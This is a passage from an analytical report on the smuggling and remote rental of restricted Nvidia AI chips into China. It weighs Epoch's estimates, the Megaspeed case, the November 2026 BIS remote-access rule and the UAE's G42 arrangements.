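| 40% | 705,000 | 383,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Dividing the full list by 25 per cent therefore gives more than twice Epoch's median, and most of the difference comes from the discounts. The remaining gap, between 612,000 and 530,000, probably comes from the shape of Epoch's distributions. Its draws may not centre on the midpoints used here, and the median of a simulation generally differs from the result of putting each input's median into the formula.

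Epoch puts the detection rate at 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note, with almost the same median. The difference hardly affects the middle of the estimate, but it changes the low end, where the discounted total is 255,000 at a detection rate of 60 per cent and 191,000 at 80 per cent.

Neither range comes from data on smuggled chips. Epoch drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier transactions. The argument is reasonable, but chip smuggling may still be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion.

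### The estimate from the Chinese market

Epoch's other model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It generally assumed that each seller handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

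The midpoints of the 2024 ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or 117,000 chips in total. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through such sellers and that other buyers arrange their own imports, which raises the total to about 143,000. Its full simulation gives a higher 2024 median of 169,000, partly because a few very large sellers can raise the total much more than small sellers can lower it.

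For April to July 2025, Epoch allowed for even larger sellers. The US government had just restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in those months, and one seller reportedly handled almost $400 million. Over both years, the market model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

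Epoch combined the two models by averaging their draws, with more weight on the diversion model, and got a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is close to the higher of the two models' medians because both models occasionally produce very large totals. Suppose, with invented figures, that each model gives 500,000 in 60 per cent of draws and 1.5 million in the rest. Each model's median is 500,000, but both draws are low only 36 per cent of the time, so the median of their average is 1 million.

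Averaging the two models also narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors differ. Both rely partly on the same newspaper reports about several of the same smugglers, so the combined interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Epoch calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion model alone allows for a much lower total.

### How the estimate compares with others

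CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made an estimate for 2025. Epoch compared both with its own estimates, and the table gives the medians with 90 per cent intervals.

| Period | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
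| 2024 | Epoch | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The estimates differ more in compute than in number of chips, because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried newer chips. For 2025, it assumes that about half were B200s or B300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Super Micro charges and the Financial Times' reporting both support this.

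The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch took much of its market model from CNAS. CNAS does have some evidence of its own from the Chinese market, where it found 132 online listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips that don't exist.

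All this evidence makes it very likely that smugglers have moved more than 100,000 H100-equivalents into China, and the best guess is several hundred thousand. More than a million is possible, but that estimate depends on assuming a low detection rate, which nobody can check.

### Nvidia's denials

In mid-May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. If the Super Micro charges are accurate, smugglers had moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers to China in the preceding weeks. A server's weight makes it hard to carry in luggage but does little to stop smugglers who hire a freight company.

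Nvidia's more recent statements are narrower. A spokesperson told Gerut in 2026 that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because the company does not service or support diverted systems. The lack of support is a handicap for large installations, which need regular repairs and software updates. But Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so buyers evidently expect them to work. In early December, Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed but would investigate, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

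Nvidia has reasons to understate the problem. It has already been paid for every smuggled chip, and proof of large-scale smuggling strengthens the case for rules that would limit its legal sales. Groups that campaign for tighter controls have an incentive to overstate it.

By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but about a third of the compute in China. Even the low end of Epoch's range would be about a fifth of China's total, which is the more useful comparison for judging whether the controls work. The total amount of smuggled compute still overstates what a single laboratory can do with it, because 660,000 H100-equivalents spread over many buyers can't all be used in one training run.

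### Checking where a chip is

The replica servers in the Super Micro case had the right labels, but they could not have answered a question that only a genuine chip can answer. Location verification uses such a question to check both that a chip is genuine and roughly where it is:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
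3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server at a known location to a chip and back, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. In practice the limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre. A server in Johor, the Malaysian state that has many of the region's data centres, could therefore confirm that a chip was not in China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

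If a chip stops replying to the location test, its owner may have smuggled it, unplugged it or put it on an isolated network, and someone still has to go and find out which. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from another machine. The test shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so it does nothing about Chinese customers who rent chips abroad.

CNAS wants chip designers to provide location verification in software, and suggests that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of import. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for such checks, argues that they would let American companies export more, because BIS could approve sales that now look too risky. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told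 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the idea, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it. Nothing is in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 8 December the act was part of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says Congress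 was on track to pass them within days. The act had not yet become law, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

The bill may not lead to any tracking, though it is often described as a chip-tracking law. Under the version the committee approved in March, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and it could choose the type. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists the main options as regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and timed signals to a landmark server. If the department chose audits alone, it would rely on the kind of check that the Super Micro defendants allegedly used replicas to prepare for.

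Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a company could hide evidence before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, and the Commerce Department could still choose to make its visits unannounced. But Rehman is right that advance warning could help a company hide evidence, as the Super Micro allegations illustrate.

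### What inspectors can and can't do

Inspectors can detect large-scale diversion by checking a small random sample of a buyer's servers, provided that they switch the machines on and the buyer has no time to prepare. If a fifth of the servers have gone to China and the inspectors ask to see 20 picked at random from the sales records, the chance that all 20 are still there is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent. However, the remaining servers could still be diverted the following week.

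BIS has few people to enforce export controls. CNAS reported in 2025 that the agency's budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls of all kinds. CNAS also estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. Congress has since approved another $44 million. Gerut reports that the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls.

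Rewarding informants may cost less than hiring inspectors. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. A diversion on the scale alleged at Super Micro needs salespeople, warehouse workers and freight agents, and any of them could report it for a reward. Even with a good tip, though, cases are slow. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in export enforcement, told Gerut that most investigations take years. By the time prosecutors bring charges, the buyers in China may already have used the chips for most of their useful life.

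## Renting restricted chips in third countries

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country without smuggling anything. A cloud company buys the servers and installs them in a country such as Malaysia. The Chinese customer rents some of them, sends its code and data over the network, and manages the training from its own offices. When the model is finished, the customer downloads the weights.

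If the customer rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days at a hypothetical $2 per chip per hour, the rent would be about $43 million, whereas buying the chips at $25,000 each would cost $250 million. At a third of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold that the AI Diffusion Rule set for controlling a model's weights. Downloading the finished model could then take a few hours.

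The chips stay in Malaysia, where inspectors can count them and the cloud company can end the customer's access. But nobody can take back the finished model. Even a customer who lost access partway through training would probably have a saved copy of the model and could continue training it elsewhere.

| | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | The buyer in China | A cloud company in a third country |
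| Whether inspectors can count them | Only if they can find them in China | Yes, if the owner lets them in |
| Whether anyone can cut off the user | Hardly, beyond refusing repairs and updates | Yes, at any time |
| What the user keeps | The chips and the models | The models |
| American law before November 2026 | Illegal | Generally legal |

### Why renting was generally legal

The export rules did not apply if an engineer in China logged in to a server in Malaysia, because the engineer was not shipping or transferring a chip. BIS took this view of cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in a country even if shipping the same chips there required a licence.

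BIS was stricter about owning chips than renting them. Its 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not freely buy H100s, but it could rent them from a Singaporean cloud company.

For a year, even the limit on ownership was in doubt. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS said the requirement still applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The guidance also let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, but BIS did not define the term.

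### Megaspeed

The main test of these rules is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) compiles the press reports about it. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that mainland China has received about 40,000 H200s since the US government allowed those sales in December 2025, less than a third of Megaspeed's total.

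Megaspeed's purchases were lawful without a licence only if it was not a Chinese company, but it had close ties to China. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of its directors were based in China. The loan does not make Alibaba its parent company. However, if investigators showed that Megaspeed's real headquarters were in China, its Singapore address would not have exempted it from the licence requirement.

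American officials also suspect some of the chips went to China. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request, found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies any smuggling.

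Counting chips in a warehouse provides weaker evidence than counting them in a working data centre, because stored chips earn no rent and may be replicas, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme. But if Nvidia's later count is right, Epoch's total for alleged diversions is too high by up to 111,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly two-fifths of that total.

Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips, but an independent count would be a useful check. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory, though Megaspeed is presumably paying for it.

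Singapore's police and customs have investigated Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025. They suspect false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police examined whether the servers then went elsewhere. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed any offence. They also judged that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

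Evertiq reports that the US Commerce Department opened its investigation earlier, in 2024, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal case. Megaspeed may therefore have kept buying chips for months after the government became suspicious. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

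The December charges against Shuwei Shao allege that he conspired to divert Nvidia AI chips on behalf of Megaspeed, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Inquisitr reports that more than 1,000 servers were involved. The US attorney in Manhattan said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, Megaspeed took part in smuggling while running a rental business that would have provided good cover for it.

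### How much of China's compute is smuggled or rented

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. Epoch's figures allow a rough check. Its median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of the compute in China, which implies a total there of about 2 million. For smuggled and rented chips to make up 48 per cent of a total that includes the rented ones, Chinese companies would have to rent about 560,000 H100-equivalents abroad:

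(660,000 + 560,000) ÷ (1,980,000 + 560,000) = 48%

The rented total is large but plausible, because one company, Megaspeed, could account for a third of it. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia first found there amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents if they are as powerful on average as Epoch assumed the missing chips were.

The estimate is still very uncertain. Holding rented compute at 560,000 and varying smuggled compute across Epoch's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million gives a combined share of 39 to 62 per cent. Rented compute may be even harder to estimate, because rental contracts are usually private and Chinese companies may use some of the chips to serve customers outside China. Epoch's figures also stop at the end of 2025, almost a year before Grunewald wrote. He co-wrote the CNAS study from which Epoch took much of its market model, so his agreement with Epoch is not independent confirmation.

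Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, a drone distributor owns the servers and got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes this.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS first restricted rental itself in a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates the movement of chips, but makes permission depend on who will use them:

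1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This includes companies with an ultimate parent there, and access through an intermediary.
2. A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips needs a licence too.
3. A data centre that was already serving them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

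BIS will decide these applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rental. It applies worldwide, including in the UAE, where BIS has otherwise lifted licence requirements.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million performance points, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points per chip. At a third of their peak speed, they would take more than six years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Computing power below the threshold is therefore enough for experiments and small models, but not for training a frontier model. Megaspeed's fleet was more than a hundred times larger than the threshold.

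BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of 20 unconnected providers, for a total of about 15,000 H100s. It would struggle to train one large model on them, but it could run 20 separate experiments or answer questions from a large number of customers.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. However, the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and Alibaba does both. A provider that relies on the exemption would have to know what its customer is running, which is much harder than identifying the customer.

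A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one even if it had no Chinese customers. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

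Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at data centres across Southeast Asia, most of all in Malaysia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Malaysia said in November that it was considering its own law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Such a law could help American inspectors, who have no police powers in Malaysia, but the country earns money from the customers it would be checking.

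### Checking who the customer is

Chip exporters and data centres must now investigate their customers, including whether people in China directly or indirectly own or control them. In practice, a provider would need to find out who owns the customer, who owns those owners, who pays the bills and who will log in. American export law generally treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge of them, so a provider can't protect itself by not asking.

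These checks should work better for chip rental than for paid access to models. Someone distilling a model can spread their questions over thousands of small accounts, but few customers rent thousands of chips for months, so a provider can investigate each one. The checks would hardly affect honest customers with small projects.

Intermediaries are the main weakness. A data centre that checked only its direct customer would have learned that Megaspeed was a Singaporean company, but not whom it served. Megaspeed had a commercial reason to keep that vague.

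Sellers have missed or ignored more obvious warnings. Grunewald points out that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for. The Bangkok firm OBON, the reported buyer in the Super Micro case, received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Even without secret records, a seller could have noticed that the servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

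American cloud companies might also report suspicious customers. In June 2026 the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said providers need legal clarity before they can report. The bill would give them that clarity, but a provider that reported a customer would still lose that customer's business.

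### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The act would not itself ban any rental. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

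The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, where it remained in June. It was not among the three chip-export bills reported to be part of the annual defence bill in December.

The November rule overlaps with the act but covers only overseas data centres. It does not appear to affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported those chips. The act could cover such rentals. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies affected by the rule, calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. A data centre operator could argue in court that it relied on what BIS had said since 2009.

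### Dependence or a way round the controls

The case for allowing rental is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. Their engineers continue to write software for Nvidia's chips, their money supports American companies instead of Chinese chipmakers, and a provider can cut them off in a crisis. BIS seems to accept part of this argument. In its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it says the United States is committed to promoting worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

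The opposing argument is that the chip controls exist to limit the models China can build, and a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to China as one trained in Beijing. China can also depend on American chips for now and still develop its own, since its government can pay for domestic chips while Alibaba rents Nvidia's.

How much leverage rental provides over a customer depends largely on what the customer does with the chips. A company that uses them to answer its users' questions needs them every day and would be hurt immediately if it were cut off, while a company training a model needs them only until the training is finished. Dependence is therefore a reasonable argument for renting out chips to run models, but a poor one for renting them out for large training runs. The two uses overlap, however, because training with reinforcement learning now involves running models on a large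 scale to produce practice answers.

A threat to cut off customers also works only if the government knows who they are and acts in time. In Megaspeed's case, American officials became suspicious in 2024, and a year later Nvidia could not find more than a third of the chips. By then, any model a customer had trained on the rest could have been in China.

Under a complete ban, some customers would buy Chinese chips instead, and others would pay smugglers more. Smuggled chips are worse for the United States than rented ones, because the buyer can keep using them for years and nobody can switch them off. BIS could reduce that risk by licensing rentals for running models and refusing licenses for large training runs, if it can check how customers use the chips.

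## What a host government and its companies can do

A host state has three powers that smugglers and tenants lack. It can order a company on its territory to hand over data or access, seize the site, or let technology pass to a third country through firms it controls. A seizure would become public within days, but an order can stay secret for years, and a transfer through a state-linked firm can look like ordinary trade. The UAE is the most useful case to study because it has the largest planned site, an AI company close to the ruling family and a long record of dealings with China.

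### Orders to hand over data

The UAE put this kind of pressure on the foreign maker of BlackBerry phones in 2010. The phones sent encrypted messages to servers outside the country, where Emirati agencies could not easily read them. In August the telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend the phones' messaging, email and web services in October. Three days before the deadline, it said the services now complied with its rules. Neither side disclosed what the company had conceded. The government could shut the company out of the market, so it didn't need to raid anything.

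A company that serves an AI model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi may keep its customers' questions, uploaded files and account details there. Officials could demand that data, a login, an encryption key or a place to install monitoring equipment. The UAE's 2021 data-protection law exempts government bodies and the security services, so it does little to protect customers from the state.

The United States has a similar power under its CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities order American companies to produce data they store abroad. But American law generally forbids those companies from giving a foreign government the content of customers' messages, unless the request comes through a treaty or similar agreement. Microsoft could therefore receive an Emirati order that it could not obey without breaking American law.

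A company can hand over only what its staff can access. If the encryption keys and the staff who control them are in the United States, an engineer in Abu Dhabi can't decrypt stored data even under threat of arrest. This protection is weaker while data is in use, because the chips have to decrypt it.

Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", in which data held in the Gulf would fall under American jurisdiction, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. Estonia already keeps copies of government records in Luxembourg on similar terms. An Emirati order to hand over the data would then breach a treaty, which would make it politically harder to issue, but Emirati police would still control physical access to the building.

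### G42 and its Chinese connections

The Emirati government hardly needs legal orders to get what it wants from G42, the company building Stargate UAE, because G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. His dual role also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a decision to share technology came from the company or the state.

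G42 used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and chip company under American sanctions, and invested in Chinese technology firms. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials feared sensitive technology might reach China through G42. The Wire China then examined corporate records and press releases and found further ties between G42 and a range of Chinese high-tech industries. Such business ties are common in the Gulf and usually legal. They show that G42 had the contacts to pass technology on, but not that it did.

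G42 replied within weeks that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, as quoted by Fortune (2023). G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also oversees the new investment vehicle that took control of those stakes, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Lawfare also noted in 2025 that TAMM, a UAE government services platform, relied on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud.

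Scientists at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence have published papers on computer vision with colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University, a blacklisted Chinese institution that works on military aircraft and missiles. The papers are public, so the greater concern is what the co-authors share informally, such as unpublished methods or access to a university's chips. There is no public evidence that the Abu Dhabi university passed controlled American technology to China this way.

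### The reports from American intelligence

The most serious allegation against G42 is that it gave Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported this in October 2025, citing intelligence the United States obtained in 2022. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two people said the technology went to Huawei, two said it went into the missiles, and two said it included software to optimise their flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any laws.

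The allegation is best treated as a credible suspicion. Several people with knowledge of the intelligence spoke to a careful newspaper, but they were describing secret reports from three years earlier, which outsiders can't check, and nobody has brought charges. Commentary such as a brief by FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, relies on the same article, so it adds no independent support. The allegation dates from before G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers, and it doesn't involve American AI chips.

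The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the CIA had sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, he gradually became the person who told Emirati officials what Washington wanted G42 to change. NDTV writes that when intelligence raised possible concerns about G42's Chinese links, he reportedly gave the Emiratis quiet hints so they could address the concerns.

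This method may well have made G42 safer, because the company did remove its Huawei equipment. But it also makes the resulting clean record harder to interpret, because a company that learns what investigators have found can either fix the problem or hide it better.

China's state-run Global Times drew a different conclusion from the same story. *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) claims that, despite their spying, the Americans could not confirm anything beyond normal business between G42 and China, and that G42 had invited them to examine its staff and databases. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this reading, and it conflicts with the Financial Times' account of the 2022 intelligence. If G42 did make the offer, it counts somewhat in the company's favour, although a database would not necessarily record an improper transfer.

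### Microsoft's terms

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) says the American government made G42 give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of the investment. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, publicly welcomed the deal because it pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

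Microsoft told Reuters in 2024 that its binding security agreement with G42 allowed it to impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would therefore not have to go to the UAE's courts to sue a company chaired by the country's national security adviser.

However, enforcement depends on Microsoft, which would risk its large investment in G42 and its growing business in the UAE if it accused G42 of a breach. The agreement also does not cover OpenAI and Oracle, which will operate Stargate UAE and need terms of their own.

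### From licences to an approved list

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. Each sale still needed a licence, and BIS was slow to grant them. The first licences, in October 2025, reportedly covered no chips for G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised the sale of 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts. Only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

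On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, the group for close American allies. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence for AI chips but exempts a list of approved buyers.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
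| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No end date |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes | They can apply to join the list |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, and the separate bans on dangerous uses and blacklisted users still apply. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some press reports that AI chips are licence-free for the UAE as a whole. But the change is large for G42, the biggest Emirati buyer, which no longer needs Washington's permission for each purchase and faces no BIS limit on the number of chips.

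G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. BIS did not say how much American ownership this requires. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. American owners would give Washington more legal control over G42. But the data centres and most of the staff would presumably stay in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could still give the staff orders.

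### The security terms that remain

When BIS stops requiring licences, it also gives up its easiest way of imposing security conditions. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, had listed the protections a Gulf deal should include in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025). Set against that list, the public terms for G42 are patchy:

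- **Chinese equipment and owners.** G42 has reportedly removed its Huawei equipment, but the July rule does not require it to stay away from Chinese suppliers or investors.
- **Cybersecurity.** The rule sets no standard for data centres that hold advanced models.
- **Reporting.** Exporters must keep records, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but G42 has no published duty to report regularly where its chips are.
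- **Resale.** G42 still needs permission to pass chips to a buyer that is not on the approved list, or to send them to a restricted country.
- **Chinese customers.** The July rule did not restrict remote access, a gap that BIS mostly closed with its November rule on rented chips.

Private contracts or unpublished promises between the governments may fill some of the gaps. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues in Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, that the new status will strengthen security rather than weaken it, and he calls some of the commentary "inaccurate". His company has a great deal to gain from the rule and could support his case by publishing its security terms.

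In November the UAE also joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) says the signatories set out a "common understanding" of sensitive technologies and proposed five working groups. The declaration is useful diplomacy, but it doesn't replace inspections or penalties.

### What the United States received

BIS justified the July rule by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran, its own export controls and its investments in America, which BIS values at over $1 trillion. Most of these benefits already existed. Just Security found that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments or visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The main exception is the promise to make G42 an American company.

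Critics also point to money that went to President Trump's family. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX then used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the July rule corrupt and demanded that officials testify.

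CNBC notes that the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced it. The payments are a good reason for Congress to investigate, because they gave the president's family a financial interest in good relations with the buyer. They don't prove that he traded chips for money, and the UAE's support in the war gave the administration another reason to reward it.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions and similar ties to China, but the July rule did not extend the UAE's privileges to it. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, first ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips and has spoken of acquiring 600,000 over three years. It received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. Because Saudi buyers still need licences, BIS can set new security conditions as their orders grow.

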